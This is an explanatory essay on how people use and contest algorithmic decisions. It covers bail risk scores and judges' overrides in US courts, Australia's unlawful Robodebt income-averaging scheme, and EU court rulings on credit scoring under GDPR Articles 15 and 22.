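The Public Safety Assessment, which courts in Dane County, Wisconsin have used, draws on nine factors about a defendant's age and criminal history. It does not use race or gender. As Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) describe in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, it grades the risk that the defendant will miss a court date and the risk of a new crime, each on a six-level scale, and flags whether a new *violent* crime is likely. A fixed formula then turns the grades into a recommendation for either cash bail or a "signature bond", which requires no payment.

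*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied a large mid-Atlantic city with its own risk score. The system assigns points for facts such as age at first arrest, past convictions, pending charges and being on probation. The points add up to between 0 and 30 for the risk of a new arrest and between 0 and 73 for the risk of missing court. The judge sees each total as a grade from 1 to 6. The system recommends detention for defendants with a 6 for new arrests, about 16 percent of cases. It recommends release for the others, usually with check-ins by phone or in person.

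The judge sees these grades in a written report that also contains facts the score leaves out, such as the defendant's race, address and detailed charges. A pretrial services officer can add warnings, for example that the defendant threatens a witness, and can recommend departing from the algorithm. Judges usually decide from this report before the hearing. The hearing generally lasts less than five minutes, with the defendant appearing by video from the jail.

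The judges in this city were trained in the points system and could recompute the totals themselves. Their epistemic distance from the score was therefore much smaller than a radiologist's from a neural network, and they probably had reasons for overriding it other than difficulty following the calculation. It was much harder for them to know whether the score's predictions were right.

### Kentucky's judges return to old habits

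*Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) studied what happened after Kentucky made risk assessments mandatory. According to The Intercept (2020), the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months, and by more among people the tool rated low or moderate risk. By the start of 2016, more than half of the increase had disappeared. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges "were going back to their prior ways".

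Courts record a bail decision for every defendant, so these figures are complete. They show that requiring judges to consider a score had a large effect that didn't last. They don't show whether the judges were wrong to return to their earlier practice, because that depends on how defendants would have behaved if the judges had decided differently.

### The outcomes nobody sees

If a judge releases a defendant rated high-risk, the court learns whether he returns to court and whether police arrest him again. But if she detains one rated low-risk, nobody learns what he would have done if released. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Studying only released defendants doesn't solve it, because judges may have released those who looked safest at each risk level.

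To get around the problem, Angelova and colleagues compare judges with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 80 percent of defendants, they compare the rate of misconduct (missing court or a new arrest) among those defendants with the rate the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the 80 percent with the lowest scores. Without matching release rates, a judge who ranks defendants the same way as the algorithm but is stricter would seem to be better at predicting.

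The judge detained some people whom the algorithm would have released, so their outcomes are missing. But the city assigns cases to judges by a rota, which is close to random among defendants arrested at the same time. Each judge therefore sees a similar mix of people, and the behavior of those released by more lenient judges shows how some of the people detained by stricter judges would have behaved. For example, judges who release 80 percent of a group might see misconduct in 12 percent of those released, and judges who release 90 percent might see it in 13 percent. Extending that line to a release rate of 100 percent would give an estimate of 14 percent for the whole group.

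The estimated share of judges who do worse than the algorithm depends heavily on this extra information. Without it, Angelova and colleagues could have assumed anything from every detained defendant behaving well if released to every one misbehaving, and the share could be anywhere from 0 to 98 percent.

### Most overrides made decisions worse

The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. Judges overrode 12 percent of recommendations to release and 54 percent of recommendations to detain. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm would have at the same release rate. On average, the misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than under the algorithm, or about 300 extra offences a year.

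An estimated 69 percent of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. The standard error is 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be under half. The result also implies, surprisingly, that detained defendants would have misbehaved less often if released than the people whom judges did release. Judges released 83 percent of defendants, of whom 15.9 percent misbehaved, and the estimated rate for all defendants is 14.7 percent, so the detained would have misbehaved only about 9 percent of the time. But a one-point error in the 14.7 percent estimate, which is quite likely, would change the 9 percent figure by about six points.

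The comparison with the algorithm is more robust. Angelova and colleagues also extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and, beyond that point, assumed the best case for the judges. At least 87 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

### A randomised trial in Dane County

Kosuke Imai, James Greiner and colleagues ran an experiment in Dane County that randomly determined whether the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment in each case. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes it as the first real-world randomised trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions. Case assignment lasted 30 months, from 2017 to 2019, but *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) points out that the 2020 analysis covers only one judge.

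Ben-Michael and colleagues returned to a slightly updated version of these data in October 2024. The percentages below follow from their published counts.

| | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% |
| Matched when the recommendation was a signature bond | 85% | 89% |
| Matched when the recommendation was cash bail | 43% | 52% |
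| Judge required cash bail | 25% | 26% |

Seeing the score moved the judge's decisions slightly closer to its recommendations but did not make them harsher overall. When the two disagreed, the score's recommendation was usually harsher, and the judge still rejected almost half of its recommendations for cash bail.

To find out whether the score improved decisions, the researchers counted two mistakes: giving a signature bond to someone who then misbehaves, and requiring cash bail from someone who would have behaved well without it. The court never sees the second mistake directly, but it can be written as a difference:

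mistakes = bonds for people who misbehave + (all people who would behave − bonds for people who behave)

The only unknown is how many people would behave if everyone got a signature bond. Risk scores were randomly assigned to cases, so that number should be the same in the groups with and without scores, apart from chance differences, and it cancels out when one group's mistakes are subtracted from the other's.

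Suppose a judge decides 1,000 cases without the score and 1,000 with it, and gives signature bonds to 750 people in each group. Without the score, 150 of the 750 misbehave and 600 don't. With it, 140 misbehave and 610 don't. If 800 people in each group would behave, the judge makes 150 + (800 − 600) = 350 mistakes without the score and 140 + (800 − 610) = 330 with it. If only 700 would behave, the judge makes 250 mistakes without the score and 230 with it. The score prevents 20 mistakes in both cases, even though nobody knows the true number of mistakes.

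In the real trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement. They also estimated what would have happened if the score alone had determined each decision. No defendant's case was decided that way, so the method gives only a range of possible answers. Still, for missed court dates and new violent crime, decisions based on the score alone would have been wrong significantly more often than the judge's. They would have required cash bail from too many people who would have behaved without it. Replacing the judge with a large language model also led to worse decisions.

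This result need not contradict the mid-Atlantic one, because the two studies tested different things. Angelova and colleagues let the algorithm release as many people as each judge did, so they tested only how well it ranks defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendations as issued, including a cut-off that would have required cash bail in about 36 percent of cases, compared with the judge's 25 percent. A score can rank defendants well and still produce bad recommendations if the cut-off is too low. The Dane County judge may also have been unusually good, which a study of one judge can't rule out.

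*Triage Score* (2026), which uses a separate trial in Utah, deals with the missing outcomes differently, by inferring how detained defendants would have behaved from similar defendants whom judges released. The researchers had all the information available to the judges, so they could adjust for everything that might have influenced a decision. The method works only if no unrecorded differences remain between the detained and released defendants.

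### Do judges dislike the score?

Judges who override a risk score may be showing algorithm aversion. Evidence for this would be judges giving the same recommendation more weight when it came from a person, or no longer using the score after seeing it fail, as people did in laboratory experiments. The Kentucky figures are consistent with algorithm aversion, but also with judges returning to an old habit.

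The mid-Atlantic judges' release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation changed from release to detain, so they didn't behave like people who reject algorithms as such. The less accurate judges also overrode recommendations no more often than the others.

Angelova and colleagues also looked at what judges did after police arrested an unrelated defendant for a serious violent crime while he was out on pretrial release. Judges' release rates fell by 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts, then returned to normal. In most of the additional overrides, judges detained defendants the score rated low-risk. Judges who had lost faith in the score would have reason to override it in both directions, so this looks more like alarm about crime than distrust of an algorithm.

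Individual judges may still be averse to risk scores. *Judging Risk* found that judges in Virginia varied widely in how they used risk assessments at sentencing and were divided in their attitudes to them. But sentencing judges may pursue several aims, so their low use of a score is weak evidence of aversion.

### What the better judges know

If a judge's overrides rest on useful private information, the defendants that judge releases should have a lower misconduct rate than those the algorithm would release at the same release rate. About 10 percent of the mid-Atlantic judges passed this test. Judges' performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half fairly well (a correlation of 0.64, after allowing for statistical noise), so passing was not just luck.

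The stronger judges resembled the weaker ones in gender, race, politics and years of experience, but were less likely to be former police officers. Both groups used the facts in the score in nearly the same way. Both also made the mistake of being 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release people on probation or parole than other people with the same score, which already counts that fact. They may have been counting it twice, as radiologists did with a patch that both they and the software had seen.

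Angelova and colleagues then trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the score's inputs. The stronger judges did better than the model of their own decisions and the weaker judges did worse than theirs, so the difference probably came from information outside the score. The weaker judges were harsher on people with no telephone or an out-of-state address, though neither is a strong predictor of risk. They were also more lenient towards people whose files included warnings from the pretrial officer, even though those warnings predict misconduct. After the unrelated violent arrest, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the stronger judges' rate barely changed.

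In a survey of 28 of the judges, the stronger ones reported giving more weight to mental health, drug use and money, and less to race. They also imposed drug and alcohol conditions and supervision more often, and cash bail less often. This complicates the claim that they are better at predicting misconduct, because a judge who sends a defendant to drug treatment may prevent an arrest that the score correctly predicted. Preventing that arrest would still be a good reason to override a recommendation to detain, but adding more facts to the score wouldn't reproduce the effect of the treatment.

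### Judges with other aims

A judge can also agree with the score's prediction but override it because she has other goals. In that case, her overrides would change with her incentives, even if defendants were no more dangerous than before. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found this pattern around elections. Judges facing competitive partisan elections were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal, while misconduct hardly changed.

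In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30 to 40 percent. Albright suggests that recommendations reduce judges' liability for mistakes. If so, judges who appear to trust a score may be following it partly because it lets them share the blame. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) offers similar evidence from interviews in four large criminal courts, where judges under pressure from heavy caseloads and public scrutiny selectively cited scores to justify punitive decisions.

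In the mid-Atlantic city, the law tells bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Angelova and colleagues checked whether the weaker judges were pursuing another goal, such as preventing only violent crime or treating racial groups more equally. When they weighted each offence by its cost to society, 91 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The stronger judges also tended to be fairer to non-white defendants, so the weaker judges weren't giving up accuracy for fairness. These tests don't rule out a wish to avoid blame, and the election results suggest that this wish is real. The evidence suggests that a few judges have useful information, many are misled by what they add to the score, and some overrides have little to do with prediction.

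Angelova and colleagues suggest giving judges regular feedback about released defendants who got into trouble. But this would tell a judge only about her mistaken releases, which she is already more likely to hear about than her mistaken detentions. A court could also show her how defendants like those she jailed behaved when other judges released them.

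## Robodebt: welfare debts that were hard to dispute

A bail judge who disagrees with a risk score can override it, but people subject to an algorithmic decision have to persuade someone else to change it. Australians faced this problem when their government claimed they owed it money under a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The Department of Human Services, which paid welfare benefits through an agency called Centrelink, designed the scheme to recover supposed overpayments going back to the financial year 2010–11. According to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*, it ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people.

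### Spreading a year's pay over 26 fortnights

How much benefit a person could get in a fortnight depended on what she earned in that fortnight. The tax office had a figure for her income over the whole year. As LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* describes, an automated process compared the tax office's figures with the department's, and the department spread the annual income evenly across the year:

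averaged fortnightly income = annual income / 26

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and earns nothing for the next 13 while she claims a benefit. She reports all this correctly. Averaging her annual income of A$26,000 over 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 for each one, including those when she had no work. She therefore appears to have hidden A$13,000 of earnings from Centrelink.

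The size of the false debt depends on the benefit rules. Under an invented rule, the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200. Someone earning A$1,000 a fortnight would get A$200, so the woman seems to have received A$400 too much in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,200 in total. A man who also earned A$26,000 in 13 fortnights, but claimed the benefit in those same fortnights and hid his pay, would have been entitled to nothing, because he earned A$2,000 a fortnight.

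| | Woman who worked, then claimed | Man who claimed while working |
|---|---|---|
| Annual income | A$26,000 | A$26,000 |
| Averaged fortnightly income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Debt according to averaging | A$5,200 | A$5,200 |
| Real debt | A$0 | A$7,800 |

The honest woman and the dishonest man get the same bill, which is too high for her and too low for him. Better software could not have fixed this, because an annual total doesn't show when someone earned the money.

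Averaging gives the right answer for people who earn the same amount all year. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the later public inquiry, points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that many people on benefits have uneven earnings. This is especially likely for students, because the academic year and the tax year begin at different times.

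### Why such a simple sum was hard to dispute

The Robodebt calculation was simple enough to do by hand. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer who notes that Robodebt was not technically an AI system. It had none of the complexity that keeps a radiologist from following how a neural network reaches a result, yet the people who received the bills still had little idea how the department had produced them.

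The debts were hard to dispute partly because the automated letters did not explain the basis for them, according to UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response*. The woman in the example had only a total to dispute. If her letter had included the department's assumption that she earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, she could have seen the mistake at once, because she knew when she had lost her job.

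The department was also distant from the facts. A welfare recipient knew more than Centrelink about her own work during the year, unlike a loan applicant, who knows less than the bank about how borrowers like her behave. The department left the recipient to supply the missing dates, which in 2016 could mean finding payslips from 2010. Townsend, an expert quoted in LSJ, says the scheme in effect shifted the burden of proving whether a debt existed from Centrelink to the recipient.

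Townsend also explains why this was unlawful. To raise a debt, Centrelink had to be satisfied that it had overpaid the person in a particular fortnight, and an average across a year can't show that. The department had used averaging before Robodebt. The main legal objection was to using it as the only evidence.

It was also hard to find a person to talk to. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) made 57 recommendations, including more face-to-face support for vulnerable people, more social workers, and communication in plain language. But human involvement alone would not have been enough. BTW Media notes that Robodebt was several successive programs, with a manual version in 2015, an online one from 2016, and later changes that involved more staff. An official who divides a person's annual income by 26 gets the same false debt as the computer. To correct it,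 the official would have to ask when the person worked and have the authority to cancel the debt based on the answer.

### Who paid and who objected

Some people did as the department asked. Nicole Hibbert-Smith told SBS's *'We're not bad people'* that she "did exactly what I was told". She gathered the information, the department recalculated her debt, and she borrowed money to pay it. She took part in the class action that later succeeded, but said that doing as she was told had left her unable to claim compensation. This is probably because the settlement concerned debts that relied on averaging, while hers had been recalculated from her own records.

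TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* reports that the government later agreed to repay more than A$720 million, around two-fifths of the A$1.73 billion it had claimed. TRT World also writes that the scheme "recovered" A$1.76 billion, which fits with the repayment figure only if it includes demands that people never paid. The repayment total doesn't show how many people paid willingly. The government used private debt collectors, so some people may have paid more because they feared a collector than because they agreed with the bill.

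Others complained to politicians. Wilkie (2023), in *Royal Commission blows lid on Robodebt*, recalls hearing from many distressed constituents as a member of parliament. He says he raised the alarm as early as 2016, in public, with ministers and with the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments. The scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of that year, but the government kept it going for almost three more years.

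A recipient could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could overturn the department's decision. This came closest to fully contesting a debt, and it often worked. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the tribunal's lower tier struck down the use of averaging in numerous cases. The department kept using averaging against everyone else.

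A ruling of this kind cancelled only one person's debt. If 1,000 people received false bills and 50 of them appealed and won, 950 bills would still stand, even though every appeal had exposed the same fault. For a ruling to help the other 950, senior officials would have to act on it or other recipients would have to hear about it. The Commission recommended that the departments set up systems to alert their leaders to significant tribunal decisions, and that the tribunal's successor publish lower-tier decisions that matter for the law. Until such decisions were published, a recipient who had never met a welfare lawyer had little chance of learning that someone else had already won with the same argument.

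The Ombudsman could look beyond individual cases, but he needed the department's cooperation. iTnews' *Gov offers another $475m compensation for Robodebt victims* reports the Commission's finding that public servants behaved in ways "designed to mislead and impede the Ombudsman". The department's secrecy therefore kept the Ombudsman at a distance, as well as the people it billed.

### The court case, the inquiry and the settlements

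The scheme ended after recipients went to the Federal Court. Deanna Amato challenged a debt that the department had calculated by averaging her income, and in November 2019 the court declared the debt invalid with the government's consent. The department therefore never had to defend averaging before a judge. That month the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based solely on averaged income.

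The law firm Gordon Legal had meanwhile begun a class action, in which many people sue together. This was better suited to the problem than separate appeals because one case could cover everyone with the same kind of debt. In 2020 the government settled the case and reduced to zero all debts based wholly or partly on averaging. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) records that the prime minister, Scott Morrison, apologised for the scheme in June 2020.

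In August 2022, a new government set up the royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence. Its head, Catherine Holmes, heard 115 witnesses and reported in July 2023. She found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the Social Security Act, and called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Extracts in Self-Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* criticise the scheme's rushed introduction, the lack of thought about its effect on recipients, and the "dishonesty and collusion" that hid its lack of a legal basis. The Commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

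Evidence from the inquiry led the plaintiffs to appeal against the 2020 settlement. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to the court's approval. The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* gives the components of the total:

| Redress | A$ million |
|---|---|
| Debts cancelled or refunded | 1,760 |
| Earlier damages | 112 |
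| Settlement of 2025 | 475 |
| Total | 2,347 |

The government also agreed to cover up to A$13.5 million in legal costs and about A$60 million in administration costs, taking the total to about A$2.4 billion. It had promoted the scheme as a way to recover A$1.7 billion. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) put the net cost to the government at A$565 million. The 2025 settlement would bring that to more than A$1 billion.

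Compensation has not settled who was to blame. In a sealed chapter that the government has since released, the Commission recommended civil and criminal investigations. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reports that all of them are complete.

There is also disagreement about whether a similar scheme could happen again. Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice After the Robodebt Royal Commission* that reforms offer individuals more protection but do little about the structural causes of such schemes. According to a harsher opinion piece in The New Daily (2026), Australia still lacks both the consistent law on automated decisions and the monitoring body that the Commission recommended. It adds that under some newer programs, a reviewer can only order a fresh assessment, after which the system decides again. If so, a person can win a review without reaching anyone who can change the result.

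### Moral distance

The people who designed Robodebt were also distant from the people it affected. Villegas-Galaviz and Martin (2023), in *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care*, use "moral distance" to mean a separation between decision-makers and the people their decisions affect that makes it easier to treat those people badly. The idea draws on the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman, who argued that it is easier to be cruel to someone we neither see nor hear.

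Villegas-Galaviz and Martin divide moral distance into proximity distance, which comes from separation in space, time or culture, and bureaucratic distance, which comes from hierarchy, complex processes and rigid adherence to principles. They give the example of Amazon, which rates delivery drivers by algorithm and dismisses them by email. A human manager might have driven the route and would have to speak to the driver before firing her. Automation removes that conversation, in which the manager might have learned that the data were misleading.

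They don't discuss Robodebt, but much of their account fits it. An official who never meets the woman in the example doesn't hear that she lost her job in December. The work also passes from the tax office to the department to a debt collector, and each can regard the error as someone else's responsibility. BTW Media lists front-line staff among those who noticed the problems early, as the theory would predict, since they were closest to the recipients. But they had little power to stop the scheme. The Commission recommended better ways for such staff to give feedback and some time in front-line jobs for senior officials.

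Villegas-Galaviz and Martin accept that distance can be useful because it reduces favouritism. Their remedy is an ethics of care, which pays attention to particular circumstances, relationships and vulnerability instead of relying on principles alone. This would have helped with the letters and the debt collectors. It is a less convincing answer to the averaging, because the law already required officials to consider each fortnight. Following the law strictly would have protected recipients whether or not anybody felt sympathy for them.

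Moral distance also doesn't excuse the concealment. Villegas-Galaviz and Martin distinguish moral distance from moral disengagement, in which people convince themselves that they are doing no harm or that ethical principles don't apply to them. Someone who has never met a recipient may not realise what a false debt does to her, but hiding legal doubts about a scheme requires knowing enough to have stopped it.

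### What officials do with a computer's advice

In *Computer Says No*, Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021) observe that employees often remain responsible for decisions but have no say in whether their organisation adopts a decision-support system. The organisation may also expect them to decide faster. The paper cites research in which such employees either worked around the system or, if they had little say, accepted its decisions without question. Employees in this position can accept a decision without believing that the computer is right.

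Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested how people in an official's position use advice. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some read that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. The researchers found no evidence that participants followed the algorithm more than the expert, so the experiment did not support the idea that people defer to computers in particular.

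A further experiment repeated this result and varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. The source of the advice made no significant difference. A later experiment with Dutch civil servants did not find the same pattern, but it took place shortly after a scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits, which may have made them more careful.

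These results contradict the flight simulator experiments less directly than they seem to. Skitka compared people who had an automated aid with people who had none, whereas Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared two sources of advice. People could follow both sources too readily and still not defer more to the algorithm than to the other source.

Selective adherence may be relevant to Robodebt because of the stigma around welfare. An official who already suspects that recipients cheat has little reason to question a computer's finding that one of them hid her earnings. Hibbert-Smith seemed to have this suspicion in mind when she told SBS "We're not bad people". The Commission told Services Australia, which now runs Centrelink, to avoid language that reinforces shame. The link to selective adherence remains a guess, because nobody has tested whether officials in the scheme doubted some debts less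 than others.

Training might make individual officials better at using automated advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a sample from the United States Military Academy was less prone to automation bias than the general public. But the paper also notes that some harm from military AI would come from leaders' decisions rather than operators' bias. The same was true of Robodebt, where even a well-trained official would have worked for leaders who wanted the savings and relied on an annual income figure that couldn't show who owed money.

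### Paying without trusting

In most of the experiments on advice, people could ignore an algorithm they doubted without losing anything, but Robodebt recipients could not. Suppose a woman receives a bill for A$1,000 and is certain that she doesn't owe it. She thinks she has a 40 percent chance of convincing the department, and finding old payslips and waiting on the phone feels to her like losing A$500. Contesting the bill would save her A$400 on average, which is less than the A$500 she feels she would lose, so she pays, accepting a result she neither trusts nor believes.

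Other recipients may have paid because they assumed the government's computer must be right, or because they could no longer remember what they had earned five years earlier. The payments look the same in the department's accounts, so the A$720 million in repayments is almost no evidence of how many people trusted the scheme, and no evidence that its debts were real.

The woman would decide differently if the department changed how it treated her. A letter that showed the averaged figure might raise her chance of success to 60 percent, making a challenge worth A$600. If Centrelink had to obtain the payslips, contesting the bill would also take her much less effort. The Commission recommended that the agency generally pause collection while someone disputes a debt, which would remove another reason to pay before disputing it. An agency that made these changes should expect more disputes, even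 if its calculations were no worse than before.

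## Credit scores in court: the right to an explanation and to contest

Robodebt's letters gave people a total to dispute but did not explain how the department had reached it. In the European Union, by contrast, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has since 2018 given people the right to an explanation of some automated decisions and the right to contest them. Two women tried to use these rights after companies turned them away over their credit scores, and both cases reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

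A national court settles such disputes by asking the CJEU what EU law means and applying the answer to the facts. In these cases, the CJEU interpreted two articles of the GDPR. Article 22 gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 also lets them demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

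### When a score is already a decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells credit scores to banks and other firms. It groups a person with others who share certain characteristics and predicts that she will behave as they did. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, concerns OQ, a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she believed was wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its method in broad terms, but would not reveal which facts it used or how much each counted, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

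The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint, and she appealed to a court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22, even though another company then decides whether to lend.

The CJEU answered that it could. It interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay. Automated processing alone produced the score, so it did not matter whether a bank employee later approved the refusal. The score also affected OQ significantly because, according to the Wiesbaden court, a low one led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

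The judges also wanted to close a gap in the law that could have left applicants without an explanation when two companies divided the work. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation, because it had decided nothing. The bank could not explain the score, because a bank generally doesn't know how the agency calculated it.

The CJEU held that producing a credit score is an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract with the person. A credit agency whose scores are used this way needs one of the three exceptions, and the person scored can demand an explanation from it directly. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether Germany's law on scoring gave SCHUFA a valid exception, though the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that it did.

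The judgment makes the law depend on how people use a score, not just on whether a human takes part. This is sensible because people often follow a machine that is wrong. But the CJEU did not set a numerical threshold for "strongly". Banks that refuse almost everyone with a low score clearly meet the test. If a bank's staff overrode low scores 54 percent of the time, as the mid-Atlantic judges did with recommendations to detain, the score would probably not count as a decision.

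A bank could therefore help its credit agency escape Article 22 by having staff approve more low-scoring applicants. That would help the applicants only if the staff knew something the score left out. In the invented example of the 100 loans, a clerk who overrode the machine at random made more mistakes than one who always followed it. The clerk who overrode it would look more independent to a court, and the applicants she wrongly refused would find it harder to get an explanation.

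### A refused phone contract and a glowing credit report

The other case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract. According to the CJEU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had indicated that she could not be relied on to pay. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic behind the assessment. The agency went to court, claiming that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell her more than it already had.

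Dun & Bradstreet had told CK, for example, that it gave certain social and demographic facts about her "equal weighting". In 2019 an Austrian court found this insufficient. CK then asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling. The city refused, saying the company had done enough, although the company had provided nothing new since the ruling, and CK sued again.

The Vienna court that heard this case noticed that the information the agency had given CK, including a score, showed she had very good credit, yet its assessment for the phone company was that she could not afford €10 a month. The court appointed an expert, who thought CK needed to see the facts used about her, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. So that she could check this information was true, he also wanted the agency to disclose a list of scores it had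 calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year.

The CJEU held that Article 15 gives people a genuine right to an explanation, mainly so that they can express their view of the decision and contest it. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data in a form that person can easily understand, and it can't refuse on the grounds that the system is complicated.

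The CJEU held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is short and clear enough to count as an explanation. This fits the experiment with apartment prices, in which people who saw a model's formula were no better at noticing its worst mistakes. The judges suggested that a company could instead tell the person how much the result would have changed if her data had been different.

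If the agency gave CK a more flattering assessment than it gave the phone company, the word "actually" means it has to explain how it produced the one that lost her the contract. She can also see that assessment, and she has a separate right to check that the facts about her are correct.

### What would have changed the result

Telling someone what would have changed a decision is known as a counterfactual explanation. Suppose a bank calculates a score as follows and lends to anyone with at least 50 points:

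score = 40 + 10 × monthly income in thousands of euros + 2 × years at current address − 8 × missed payments

An applicant earns €2,000 a month, has lived at her address for one year and, according to the bank's records, has missed two payments. Her score is 40 + 20 + 2 − 16 = 46, so the bank refuses her. All of the following explanations are true:

| What the bank could tell her | New score | What she could do about it |
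|---|---|---|
| With an income of €2,400 a month, you would have passed | 50 | Look for better-paid work |
| With three years at your address, you would have passed | 50 | Wait two years |
| With one missed payment instead of two, you would have passed | 54 | Check whether she really missed both |

If she paid one of those bills on time, only the last explanation leads her directly to the mistake. A bank that told her only about her income would have given her a true and clear explanation, and she might have looked for a better job. The CJEU also expects companies to make clear which personal data they used, which should help. But it did not specify which changes in the data a company must mention, and a company has little reason to draw attention to the facts it is least sure about.

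A counterfactual explanation can also be false. CK could not have discovered this from the explanation alone, so the expert wanted other people's scores as well. The judges ruled that if a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the interests on each side and decides how much the person may see. Austria therefore could not keep its rule that people generally had no right to information that would reveal a trade secret.

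This is a good way to deal with secrecy, because a regulator can see the whole formula and rerun it with different facts, which the applicant can't do. But she still has to trust the regulator, and regulators can be wrong. Hesse's commissioner rejected OQ's complaint, and the City of Vienna thought CK had been told enough.

Both women also waited a long time. OQ complained in October 2018 and the CJEU ruled in December 2023. CK won her first ruling in 2019, but the CJEU didn't explain what the agency had to tell her until February 2025. Her phone contract would have cost €240 over two years, and hardly anyone would go to court over that sum for their own benefit. The rulings help other people much more, because courts throughout the EU have to follow them, whereas Robodebt's tribunal decisions mostly helped only the person who had appealed.

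### Plans to rewrite Article 22

*To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) notes that the SCHUFA case was the CJEU's first chance to interpret Article 22. Less than two years later, the European Commission proposed rewriting the article as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU technology rules. The new text would begin with the conditions under which companies may make automated decisions, rather than with a right not to be subject to them. It would also let a company rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision.

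European Digital Rights, or EDRi (2026), a network of campaign groups, objected that this moved Article 22 away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. The change matters because the CJEU, in the SCHUFA judgment, treated Article 22 as a ban that applies whether or not anyone complains. That protects applicants who don't know that a computer scored them.

Both the Council of the EU, where national governments sit, and the European Parliament must approve the proposal. EDRi welcomed an early Council text that appeared to drop the changes to Article 22 in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In June 2026, a draft from two parliamentary committees largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions that an earlier draft had proposed, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

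The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The Society for Computers & Law's summary, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, lists no change to Article 22 among the GDPR amendments, though it may not be complete. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations will begin once Parliament has agreed its own position. The existing Article 22 applies until the two sides agree on a new text and it takes effect.

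### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, a separate law from 2024, regulates AI systems according to how much harm they could do. It classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, along with many that courts, employers and welfare agencies use.

Article 14 requires the companies that supply high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of a possible tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". The law calls this tendency automation bias, a term from laboratory psychology.

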